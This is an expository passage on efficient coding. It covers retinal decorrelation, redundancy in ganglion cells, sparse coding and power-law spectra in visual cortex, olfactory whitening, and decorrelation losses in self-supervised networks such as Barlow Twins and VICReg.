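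Atick and Redlich compared their full solution with measurements of human contrast sensitivity at different light levels. For coarse patterns, the solution predicts approximately Weber's law, in which the smallest noticeable change is a fixed fraction of the background light. For fine patterns, where photon noise matters more, it predicts the De Vries–Rose law, in which the smallest noticeable change grows only with the square root of the background light. But a person's judgement depends on the whole visual system, so a good fit doesn't show that the retina does the whitening.

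### Less correlation, but mostly not from the surround

The first recordings looked encouraging. In *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996), Dan, Atick and Reid showed natural movies to cats and recorded from neurons in the relay station between the retina and the cortex. The neurons' responses had a flattened power spectrum, as the theory predicts. However, this tested decorrelation over time, and the centre-surround filter is supposed to work across space.

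In 2012, experimenters tested the spatial prediction by showing isolated salamander retinas a random flicker with the correlations of natural scenes. They compared the correlation between two cells' spikes with the correlation between the corresponding points of the stimulus. At a distance of 300 micrometres, the retina removed 92% of the correlation. The surround accounted for only about a quarter of this reduction and noise for about 15%. The remaining 60% came from nonlinear processing, mainly a high threshold for firing. According to the theory, the surround should cancel the centre exactly in bright, high-contrast conditions, but the measured surrounds were much weaker.

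A threshold reduces correlation because two cells can receive similar inputs without both crossing it. Suppose two cells receive Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.6, and each fires only when its input is more than 1.6 standard deviations above average, which happens about 5.5% of the time. The correlation between their outputs is then 0.28. If the inputs have a correlation of −0.6, the output correlation is only −0.06, because the cells are usually both silent and almost never fire together.

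The threshold appears to make each cell's signal more reliable, which is a different benefit from the one in the classical theory. Spikes are noisy, so a cell that fires a little all the time is unreliable. For a typical salamander cell, which averaged 1.1 spikes a second, the calculated optimum was silence 94.5% of the time and 20 spikes a second for the rest. The recorded cells transmitted a median of 73% of the information possible at their average firing rates. A similar calculation from published recordings of macaque retina gave 81%. These figures support efficient coding within each fibre. They are much weaker evidence that different fibres carry different information, because in the same model, raising the threshold made a group of cells more redundant even as their correlation fell.

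A direct measurement of information confirms that low correlation leaves plenty of room for repetition. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, recorded 1,838 pairs of salamander ganglion cells during natural movies. For a pair of cells with responses $R_a$ and $R_b$ to a stimulus $S$, they calculated

$$\frac{I(R_a;S)+I(R_b;S)-I(R_a,R_b;S)}{\min\{I(R_a;S),\,I(R_b;S)\}},$$

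where $I$ is the information that the responses carry about the stimulus. The result is 0 if the two cells carry independent information and 1 if one adds nothing to the other. Most pairs were close to 0, even among near neighbours, although some reached 0.5. Among nearby cells, about 40% of pairs exceeded 0.05, and these averaged about 0.14.

These overlaps are small, but they add up across many neighbours. Some pairs shared information at distances of up to 500 micrometres, and a typical cell had about 114 such partners. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that the population represents each cell's information about ten times over, though the figure depends on their model of how the pairwise overlaps combine. A flickering checkerboard with almost no correlations gave nearly the same total, so the redundancy comes mainly from nearby cells sampling much of the same space, rather than from the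 stimulus.

*Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports a similarly mixed result. The cells' frequency spectrum falls less steeply than that of natural scenes, but it isn't flat.

### Does the surround adapt to natural scenes?

If surrounds exist to remove correlations, they should be stronger when the stimulus is correlated. In 2013, *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* reported only a subtle increase in surround strength when the stimulus changed from white noise to flicker with correlations in space and time. Adding spatial correlations alone had a barely significant effect.

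A 2026 experiment on marmosets, a species of monkey, found a clearer change in the surrounds and still very little whitening. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, analysed 172 cells from two retinas. They modelled each cell as a linear filter followed by a nonlinearity, and fitted one model to its responses to white noise and another to its responses to natural movies. All four groups of cells had stronger surrounds under the movies. In one group, the OFF midget cells, the centres also grew, which fits the prediction about noise, since fine detail in natural scenes is weak. (OFF cells respond to decreases in light and ON cells to increases. *Midget* cells have small receptive fields and *parasol* cells larger ones.)

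Vystrčilová and colleagues then passed the movies through the fitted filters and measured how much closer to flat the spectrum became at the frequency where the effect was greatest. An artificial filter designed to whiten the movies closed 88% of the gap. The filters of ON parasol cells closed 3% when fitted to white noise and 10% when fitted to movies, and those of the other three cell groups had a negligible effect. The surrounds therefore changed in the direction that efficient coding predicts, but by far too little to whiten the movies. Part of the change might also reflect how well each stimulus reveals a cell's filter, because they had no third stimulus on which to compare the two states.

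### What happens when the eyes move

Animals' eyes jump from place to place several times a second, and between jumps they drift and tremble. These small *fixational* movements could do some of the whitening before any neuron is involved. If the eye shifts by a small distance $\delta$ across stripes of spatial frequency $f$, the brightness at a fixed point on the retina changes by up to $2\pi f\delta$ times the strength of the stripes. In natural images that strength falls as $1/f$, so the two factors of $f$ cancel, and coarse and fine patterns produce equally strong flicker. This holds only while the shift is small compared with the width of a stripe.

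Earlier work on salamander retinas proposed that fixational movements contribute to decorrelation. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*. They moved photographs according to the recorded gaze of marmosets, including both jumps and fixational movements, and showed the resulting videos to isolated marmoset retinas. OFF midget cells decorrelated the input strongly. ON parasol cells hardly did, and their firing was nearly as correlated as the brightness of the corresponding points in the video. The other two cell types fell in between. Because the videos combined both kinds of movement, the experiment doesn't show how much fixational movements help, but they are evidently not enough to decorrelate every cell type.

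In these recordings, the ON parasol cells were generally the most reliable as well as the most correlated. This makes it harder to defend efficient coding by arguing that some repetition is useful when signals are noisy. Karamanlis and colleagues don't rule out that these cells compensate for noise in other cell types, but they doubt it, partly because parasol and midget cells feed different pathways.

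They attribute this to the way a parasol cell combines signals from smaller subunits in its receptive field, rather than just adding up the light. Each subunit passes on excitation much more readily than inhibition, so a patch of texture can excite the cell even if the average brightness stays the same. When the gaze lands on a textured region, many neighbouring cells fire at once, and even ON and OFF parasol cells fire together. Mouse retinas behaved similarly.

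This complicates the 2012 result. A model in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (2018) attributed most of the retina's decorrelation to the threshold where bipolar cells, the intermediate neurons thought to form the subunits, pass on their signals. With natural gaze shifts, Karamanlis and colleagues found the opposite relationship, in which cell types with more strongly nonlinear receptive fields decorrelated less. They note that the earlier evidence came from artificial stimuli. ON parasol cells had the only filters that noticeably whitened the movies in the 2026 analysis, but their firing stayed the most correlated in Karamanlis and colleagues' recordings, so a filter's effect on the spectrum is a poor guide to how correlated the spikes are.

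### Barlow's revision

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression and economy in the number of neurons.

One reason was that the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, while the two human optic nerves together have just over 2 million fibres. Barlow had once hoped to reconcile these numbers with redundancy reduction by supposing that most cortical neurons almost never fire, but later recordings from unanaesthetised animals raised the estimated firing rates. If the cortex has more capacity than the nerves, its representation must be more redundant, because it cannot contain more information about the image than the nerves deliver. He also questioned how much compression the optic nerve needs, because photoreceptors are much slower than nerve fibres, and only a small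 proportion of photoreceptors are within their working range in moderate or bright light.

His other reason was that a compressed code makes it hard for the brain to count how often something occurs. An animal needs such counts to learn, for example, that a certain sight predicts food. A compressed code typically has many neurons active at once, and each is active for many different sights, so no single neuron's activity shows how often any one sight occurs. Ten on-off neurons are enough to give each of 1,000 situations its own pattern, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow developed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting those situations reliably takes about 1,000 neurons. The other model, which has adjustable connections between neurons, needs fewer, but still far more than ten.

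Barlow still held that the brain must discover the statistical structure of its input, but he now thought that a good code should make that structure explicit instead of removing it. Ideally, the code's units would be active rarely and independently, so that the brain could estimate how often two things coincide by multiplying their separate frequencies. This requires much more than decorrelation, and he expected it to take more neurons.

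### Spots of contrast

The decorrelation the retina achieves makes most sense as a way to send signals through a narrow nerve with few spikes. It does not produce features like those people use to describe a scene, such as a whisker or a car door. A centre-surround cell responds when a small patch is lighter or darker than its surroundings. This feature is legible in a narrow sense, because an experimenter can easily describe it and predict the cell's response to a new spot of light.

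This is because Atick and Redlich derive the filter from the power spectrum alone, which contains no information about how the stripes line up to form edges and objects. If we keep the strength of every stripe in a photograph of a cat but shift each one sideways by a random amount, the cat disappears into a cloudy texture. The spectrum stays the same, so the filter would be identical for both images.

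Some ganglion cells respond to things that are easier to name. Direction-selective cells fire for movement in a preferred direction, and Karamanlis and colleagues found that the correlations between them could exceed those in the stimulus. Barlow had suggested that certain cells in frogs detect small moving objects for the animal to snap at. His 1961 paper discusses these cells under a separate hypothesis, that sensory relays pick out signals that matter for an animal's behaviour.

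## Sparse codes and the uneven spectrum of visual cortex

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond to more specific patterns than a spot of contrast. A *simple cell* fires for a bar or an edge at one place and angle, and for stripes only if they are about the right width. Its receptive field consists of long parallel strips, some that excite the cell and some that inhibit it. The power spectrum of natural images cannot explain these cells, but sparsity explains them quite well. Recordings from thousands of neurons at once suggest that V1 does not whiten its input.

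### Learning a dictionary of image patches

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y)\approx\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel, $\phi_i$ is a pattern from a dictionary, and the coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. All patches share the dictionary, but each has its own coefficients. The algorithm looks for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise

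$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Bigl[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients. The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt patch. The second is a sparsity penalty, for which Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, with similar results. With $\log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma=1$, two coefficients of 1 cost 1.39 in total, while a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, costs 1.10. So the penalty favours loading the activity onto few coefficients. The sparse autoencoders used on language models have much the same objective, but they compute the coefficients in one pass through an encoder instead of searching for them.

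Olshausen and Field trained their model on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, which they first passed through the filter $R(f)=f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}$, with $f_0$ at 200 cycles per picture. The factor $f$ whitens the images, as in the theory of the retina, and the exponential removes the finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts. Without the whitening, coarse patterns would dominate the squared error because they have most of the power. Decorrelation is therefore a preliminary step, and the sparse code is learned from images that are already roughly white.

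Training then alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for a patch by letting them settle according to

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\propto b_i-\sum_j G_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The term $b_i$ measures how well pattern $i$ matches the patch, and $G_{ij}$ measures how much patterns $i$ and $j$ overlap, which determines how strongly they compete. Suppose two patterns have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, and the patch is an exact copy of the first. A plain filter would give responses of 1 and 0.6. With competition, the first coefficient settles at 1 and subtracts 0.6 from the input to the second, which settles at zero. With an L1 penalty that subtracts 0.1, the first settles at 0.9 and the second stays at zero, because its remaining input of 0.06 is smaller than the penalty.

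After every 100 patches, the algorithm holds the coefficients fixed and changes the dictionary:

$$\Delta\phi_i\propto\bigl\langle a_i\,(I-\hat I)\bigr\rangle ,$$

where $\hat I$ is the rebuilt patch and the angle brackets are an average over patches. Each pattern thus takes on some of what the reconstruction missed when that pattern was in use. The algorithm also adjusts the length of each pattern to keep the variances of the coefficients equal. Otherwise it could evade the penalty by making the patterns stronger and the coefficients smaller.

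Olshausen and Field started from a random dictionary of 192 patterns, each 16 pixels square. After about 4,000 updates, nearly all the patterns had become short, oriented bars and edges at various positions and scales. When they probed the coefficients with single spots, as physiologists do with neurons, the receptive fields looked much like the patterns. On average, each covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. Olshausen and Field give about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for simple cells, so the learned filters were somewhat too short for their width.

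The algorithm finds edges in photographs because photographs consist largely of things with edges. It has no built-in bias toward edges. When trained on artificial images made of a few randomly chosen pixels, it learned single pixels, and when trained on sums of a few extended gratings, it learned gratings.

### Waves, spots and edges

Principal component analysis gives quite different results on the same kind of photograph. Olshausen and Field applied it to 8×8-pixel patches and got wave-like patterns that span the whole patch. A few of the coarsest patterns look oriented, but Olshausen and Field got components that looked the same from noise with the power spectrum of natural images and no edges.

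Olshausen and Field's companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), shows what covariance misses. They took a black-and-white image of squiggly lines and recorded the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart. When they generated a new image with similar pairwise statistics, the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the statistics of whole 3 × 3 pixel blocks, the lines came back. A line is a relationship among at least three points, so a code based only on pairs cannot detect it.

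Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached similar filters by looking for independence. They took 17,595 patches, each 12 pixels square, from four scenes of trees and leaves, and whitened them with ZCA. They then trained a network to maximise the joint entropy of its outputs after an S-shaped function had squashed them. For sources that are usually near zero with occasional large values, this approximates ICA. They compared the resulting filters with the PCA and ZCA versions:

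| Whitening method | Typical filter | Excess kurtosis of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Wave across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| ZCA | One pixel minus its surroundings | 4.5 |
| ICA | Short edge at one angle | 10.04 |

Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a unit with variance 1, minus 3, so it is 0 for a Gaussian. All three codes are white and differ only by a rotation, so a covariance penalty is the same for each.

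The learned filters only partly match receptive fields in visual cortex. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very thin, while simple cells cover several octaves of spatial frequency. Their image preparation was partly responsible, because their algorithm produced filters much like Olshausen and Field's when they ran it on Olshausen's images. Some physiologists also objected that early sparse coding models produced stereotyped edge detectors and missed the variety of real receptive fields. According to the review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019), a later model reproduced this variety by limiting the number of active neurons instead of their average activity.

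These results are the best evidence that a network under the same pressure as the brain arrives at similar features. They concern individual units, not just the distances between images, so they meet the stricter version of that claim. The filters are also easy to describe, but the edges they detect are much simpler than a feature like a whisker. Olshausen and Field left open whether the same approach would explain neurons further along the visual pathway.

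### Is cortical activity sparse?

A model can predict the right receptive fields without the cortex being sparse. In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant found that natural viewing conditions made V1 activity sparser, according to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. This countered an early worry that V1 only looked sparse because experimenters used simple stimuli such as drifting bars, which leave most neurons with little to respond to. But the same review cites later recordings from mice and monkeys in which V1 responses were neither sparse nor low-dimensional.

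In 2015, Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell argued against sparse coding as a general account of the brain. Their main objection was that very sparse codes generalise poorly. If a cat and a dog activate entirely different neurons, what the brain learns about one does not carry over to the other. They also questioned sparsity as a measure and the experimental evidence for sparse coding, and argued that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses could provide benefits usually credited to sparse codes, such as fast learning.

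Their objection applies most strongly to extreme sparsity, because an edge code with a moderate number of active units still gives overlapping responses to similar patches. But the objection makes the success of sparse codes in V1 weak support for pushing sparsity as far as possible elsewhere.

### Shared responses and shared noise

Neurons give different responses when the same image appears twice, so two neurons can be correlated for two reasons. The *signal correlation* is the correlation between their average responses to different images. The *noise correlation* is the correlation between their departures from those averages. The two can even have opposite signs:

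| | Image 1, first showing | Image 1, second showing | Image 2, first showing | Image 2, second showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both neurons average 6 for image 1 and 2 for image 2, so their signal correlation is 1. On each showing, one neuron is 1 above its average and the other is 1 below, so their noise correlation is −1. The total covariance is 3, with 4 from the signal and −1 from the noise. An experimenter who ignored the repeats would find a correlation of 0.6 and couldn't separate the signal from the noise.

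Efficient coding's prediction about redundant images concerns signal correlations. In a much-cited paper, *Decorrelated Neuronal Firing in Cortical Microcircuits* (2010), Alexander Ecker and colleagues recorded from V1 in awake macaques and found almost no noise correlation, even between neighbouring neurons that preferred similar angles. Such neighbours respond to many of the same images, so their signal correlation is high. The finding therefore does not imply that V1 removes redundancy from images, although the paper's title is easy to read as evidence of whitening.

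Noise correlations vary a good deal with circumstances. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, analysed 22,705 pairs of V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. Correlations were lower for pairs that were farther apart or had different tuning, and much higher for pairs that fired more.

Even tiny noise correlations can matter in a large population. If each of $N$ neurons has noise of variance 1 and every pair has a noise correlation of $\rho$, their average has a noise variance of

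$$\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

For 1,000 neurons, this is 0.001 without correlation and 0.011 with a correlation of 0.01. But shared noise does this much harm only if it resembles a change in the stimulus. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in mouse V1. It found no ceiling on the information about small changes in a grating's angle as more neurons were included.

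### How variance falls off in mouse V1

The *eigenspectrum* of the signal correlations provides a direct test of whitening. It lists the variances of the average responses along their principal components, from largest to smallest. A white code has a flat eigenspectrum. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1 of awake mice that saw some 2,800 natural images twice each. To remove the noise, the experimenters found the principal components from one showing and multiplied each image's score on that showing by its score on the other. Noise that is unrelated between showings averages to zero in this product, leaving the variance of the signal.

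The variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$. If this held exactly for 10,000 components, the first ten would contain 30% of the variance, compared with 0.1% in a white code, and the last 9,000 would together still contain 24%. So the responses vary unevenly across many dimensions.

When Stringer and colleagues whitened natural images before showing them, the power law persisted, which suggests that the cortex does not simply inherit its uneven spectrum from the images. The simplest reading of the ICA model does not fit this result, because Bell and Sejnowski's filters turn white images into white responses. The model predicts receptive fields of about the right shape but gets the population's covariances wrong.

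### Why a flat spectrum could be fragile

Stringer and colleagues argue that a code with too flat a spectrum would overreact to small changes in the image. The simplest case is a stimulus with one property, such as an angle $\theta$. Suppose the population encodes it with waves $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$, whose variances are proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. A wave with frequency $n$ changes $n$ times as fast as one with frequency 1, so the squared sensitivity of the whole code to a small change in $\theta$ is proportional to

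$$\sum_n n^2\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With a flat spectrum and a fixed total variance, the squared sensitivity is the average of $n^2$, which is 38.5 with ten frequencies and about 3,384 with a hundred. Neighbouring angles therefore produce much more widely separated responses in the code with more frequencies. As the number of frequencies grows, the squared sensitivity stays bounded only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3.

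For a stimulus with $d$ independent properties, the number of waves with frequencies up to $k$ grows as $k^d$. The $n$th component therefore has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$, and the sum becomes $\sum_n n^{2/d-\alpha}$, which is finite only if

$$\alpha>1+\frac{2}{d}.$$

Natural images vary in many ways, so $d$ is large and the limit is close to 1. On this account, the spectrum of mouse V1 is almost as flat as a smooth code allows. When Stringer and colleagues showed the mice lower-dimensional sets of images, the spectra fell more steeply, as the formula predicts.

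Tsuyoshi Tatsukawa and Jun-nosuke Teramae dispute the premise that oversensitive codes are fragile. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (2025) proves that in a high-dimensional population, information about the stimulus need not degrade even when responses are extremely sensitive to it. They instead derive the same power law from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. Their result does not dispute the measured spectrum, but it makes it harder to infer that evolution flattened the spectrum as far as a smooth code allows.

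### Re-analyses of the spectrum

There is also some doubt about the exponent. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) point out that noise can still tilt the principal components, in which case the original method measures the signal along the wrong axes. In simulations matched to the mouse recordings, that method made the spectrum look flatter than it was. Pospisil and Pillow instead estimated averages of the powers of the variances, which does not require finding the components first, and then fitted a spectrum to these averages.

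Their method favours a broken power law for the original recordings, with a shallow slope for the first components and a steeper one for the rest. The steeper part falls about 20% more steeply than Stringer and colleagues reported, which puts mouse V1 well inside the smoothness limit instead of at its edge, and further from whitening. The first ten or so components account for roughly 30% of the variance. An exact $1/n$ law over 10,000 components would give them the same share, so the two estimates differ mostly in the tail.

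Some of the ten largest components encode the angle and width of stripes far more reliably than any single neuron does. But classic models of V1 do not explain some of the other components, even though many neurons share them. A person looking for legible features in mouse V1 would therefore find some of its strongest signals hard to name.

Other analyses support the broader picture. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applies a nonlinear estimator to the same recordings and finds a dimension of about 150, high but far below the number of neurons. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaque V1 too, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports the power law in humans as well.

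### When more variable features deserve more gain

Human perception provides a second line of evidence against cortical whitening. Whitening amplifies features less the more they vary. In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) argue that central vision does the opposite for some complex features.

They began with photographs of the savannah in Botswana, cut them into patches, whitened them to imitate early vision, and turned every pixel black or white. They then slid a 2 × 2 pixel window across each patch and measured nine correlations: four between pairs of pixels, four among triples and one among all four pixels. The four-pixel correlation depends on how often the window contains an even number of black pixels. Whitening removes the average pairwise correlations across all patches, but individual patches still differ. The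 correlations between horizontal and vertical neighbours varied most from patch to patch, followed by diagonal pairs, then the four-pixel correlation, and finally the triples.

The human experiment used artificial textures in which only one or two of these numbers differed from their values in random noise. Each texture appeared for 120 milliseconds, and participants had to say which of four positions contained the target. Four people made 47,520 judgements each. They were most sensitive to horizontal and vertical pairs and least sensitive to triples, which is exactly the order found in the photographs.

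The variability in the photographs, multiplied by a single scale factor, also predicted the sizes of these sensitivities. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the match was between 0.987 and 0.999. Random permutations rarely matched as well (p ≤ 0.0003), which is stronger evidence than the score itself, since any two lists of positive numbers can score fairly high on this scale. Variability also predicted how pairs of correlations interact in perception.

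To explain why efficient coding can call for either strategy, Hermundstad and colleagues consider a set of channels that each carry one feature. If a feature has variance $s^2$, the channel amplifies it by a gain $L$, and noise of variance 1 enters both before and after the amplification, the information that gets through is

$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{L^2s^2}{L^2+1}\right).$$

Amplification helps a signal overcome the noise added afterwards, but it amplifies the earlier noise along with the signal. However large $L$ becomes, the information cannot exceed $\tfrac12\log(1+s^2)$. The channels also have to share a fixed amount of output power. For one illustrative power budget, the best gains are:

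| Variance of the feature, $s^2$ | Best gain, $L$ |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

When a feature varies much more than the input noise, its gain falls as its variance rises, as in whitening. When the noise is stronger than the feature, the gain rises with variance, because amplifying a signal that is mostly noise wastes power. The retinal filter behaves the same way, whitening the spatial frequencies below the point where photon noise exceeds the signal and attenuating those above it.

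Hermundstad and colleagues propose that the cortex works mainly in the noisy range when it judges textures. A small patch has few pixels from which to estimate a correlation, and the resulting sampling error acts as input noise. This limit comes from the task, so it does not follow that every cortical computation should favour variable features. The proposal also excludes features that can be predicted from simpler ones, since people are poor at detecting some of these however much they vary. One deep network, built by repeated principal component analysis, uses the same principle for training.

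The experiment measured perception, not neurons, so the evidence for the cortex's role is indirect. The pixels were large and had high contrast, which rules out the obvious retinal limits, and recordings from cats found sensitivity to four-pixel correlations in the cortex but not the retina. The theory also doesn't explain why people are almost equally sensitive to the four-pixel correlation in both directions, when in natural images it varies two to six times as much in one direction as in the other.

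### The olfactory bulb whitens

Some brain circuits do whiten their input. The *olfactory bulb* is the first relay for smell, where sensory neurons from the nose connect to clusters called glomeruli. *Topological Reorganization of Odor Representations in the Olfactory Bulb* (Yaksi, Judkewitz and Friedrich, 2007) describes how odours with similar molecular features tend to activate loosely clustered glomeruli in zebrafish. Similar odours therefore begin with overlapping patterns of activity, which makes them hard to tell apart.

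In 2020, Adrian Wanner and Rainer Friedrich measured responses to odours in the olfactory bulb of a zebrafish larva, then used an electron microscope to reconstruct the bulb's complete wiring diagram. Neurons with similar tuning inhibited one another, through intermediate neurons, more than expected by chance. In simulations, this pattern of connections was necessary and sufficient to reproduce the whitening they measured. A review of smell, *Odor hedonics coding in the vertebrate olfactory bulb*, likewise credits inhibitory connections between glomeruli with decorrelating the input.

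Two linear neurons are enough to show how mutual inhibition can whiten inputs. Suppose their inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, and each neuron subtracts a third of the other's output from its own input. This inhibition divides the sum of their activities by $1+\tfrac13$ and the difference by $1-\tfrac13$. The sum of the inputs has four times the variance of their difference. The inhibition halves the sum relative to the difference, which makes the two variances equal, so the outputs are uncorrelated. A different correlation would need a different strength of inhibition, so the wiring has to suit the odours the animal encounters.

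Wanner and Friedrich focused mainly on the correlation between the patterns that different odours produce, because later circuits can classify and remember these patterns more easily when they are well separated. With more neurons than odours, complete whitening would put every pair of odours the same distance apart. The code with one unit per category has the same property, which makes it legible but not humanlike.

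## Training objectives that decorrelate or sparsify

Engineers built decorrelation into deep networks to prevent a failure that easily occurs when networks learn from photographs without labels. Their reason had little to do with brains or legibility. In a common form of this *self-supervised learning*, a network receives two distorted versions, or *views*, of the same photograph, which differ in cropping, colour or blur. Training pushes the outputs for the two views towards each other, in the hope that the output will reflect what the photograph shows rather than how it was cropped. But a network can achieve perfect agreement by giving the same output for every photograph, a failure called *collapse*. In a milder form, the units vary from one photograph to the next, but all vary together.

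### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, took their remedy from Horace Barlow's theory of redundancy reduction. Their network processes a batch of photographs, each in two views, A and B. Write $z^A_{b,i}$ for the activity of unit $i$ on view A of photograph $b$, with the unit's average subtracted. The correlation between unit $i$ on one view and unit $j$ on the other is

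$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\,z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}},$$

and the loss pushes the matrix of these correlations towards the identity:

$$L=\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

Suppose three units produce this matrix:

| | Unit 1, view B | Unit 2, view B | Unit 3, view B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, view A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unit 2, view A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
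| Unit 3, view A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The diagonal entries fall short of 1 by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the first sum, which adds the squares of these gaps, is 0.38. Most of that comes from unit 3, whose activity changes too much between views. The squares of the other entries add up to 1.30, nearly all of which comes from units 1 and 2 being close to duplicates. Zbontar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005, which gives a total of about 0.387.

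The decorrelation term matters more as units are added, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of units. It looks negligible in this example, but the real loss acts on 8,192 units, so each diagonal entry shares its row with 8,191 off-diagonal entries. If all of those were 0.1, they would add 0.41 per unit to the loss, the same penalty as for a unit whose outputs for the two views correlate at only 0.36.

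Zbontar and colleagues evaluated the network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 71.4% with both terms, 57.3% without the decorrelation term, and 0.1% without the agreement term, which is no better than guessing.

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) splits the job into three terms, for variance, invariance and covariance:

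$$s=\frac1n\sum_t\lVert z_t-z'_t\rVert^2,\qquad v=\frac1d\sum_j\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\Bigr),\qquad c=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ and $z'_t$ are the outputs for the two views of photograph $t$, $n$ is the number of photographs, $d$ is the number of units, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $C$ is now the covariance matrix within one view. The invariance term $s$ penalises differences between the two views' outputs, $v$ penalises any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1, and $c$ is the decorrelation penalty. The full loss is $25s$ plus the sum of $25v+c$ over the two views.

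VICReg would apply no variance penalty to the three units in the opening section's table of activities, even for unit 1's excess variance, because it penalizes only variance that is too low. The covariance term would be 8/3.

When Bardes and colleagues removed the variance term, the network collapsed to a constant output, which has zero covariance and so incurs no decorrelation penalty. Adding the covariance term to the agreement and variance terms raised accuracy from 57.5% to 68.6%. Decorrelation added 11 points here and 14 in Barlow Twins by making the units carry different information. After longer training, both methods reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same architecture trained with labels.

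Bardes and colleagues also measured correlations in networks trained with BYOL and SimSiam, two self-supervised methods that have no covariance penalty and avoid collapse through asymmetries between the two branches. Average correlations in these networks were also low, much lower than in VICReg without its covariance term. Isolating the effect of decorrelation therefore requires measuring correlations, because a network trained without a penalty can still have low ones.

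### The loss acts on a layer that engineers discard

In both methods, an *encoder* turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a small network called a *projector* turns those into 8,192. Both methods compute the loss on the projector's output. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder, so people who inspect a finished network usually look at units that the loss affected only indirectly.

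This weakens the case for legible units. The projector begins with a linear layer, which can undo any rotation of the encoder's output. If an encoder and projector minimise the loss, rotating the encoder's output and adjusting the projector to match would give the same loss. So if the encoder has legible axes, something other than the loss must favour them, such as a ReLU at the encoder's output.

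In another respect, the indirect pressure is stronger than decorrelation. The projector cannot produce 8,192 uncorrelated units that all vary from linear combinations of the encoder's 2,048 units, so it has to compute nonlinear functions of them. Bardes and colleagues designed it this way so that decorrelating these functions would reduce every kind of dependence between the encoder's units. For example, units 1 and 3 in the opening section are uncorrelated but not independent. A ReLU turns unit 1's deviations from its average into 0, 0, 1 and 3, which have a correlation of 0.41 with unit 3, so a penalty applied after the ReLU would detect the dependence.

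*Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) proves that minimising the variance and covariance terms on the outputs of a wide projector with random weights pushes every pair of encoder units towards independence. Two variables are independent if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. The projector computes many different functions of the encoder units, and the covariances among its outputs approximate the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, a standard measure of dependence.

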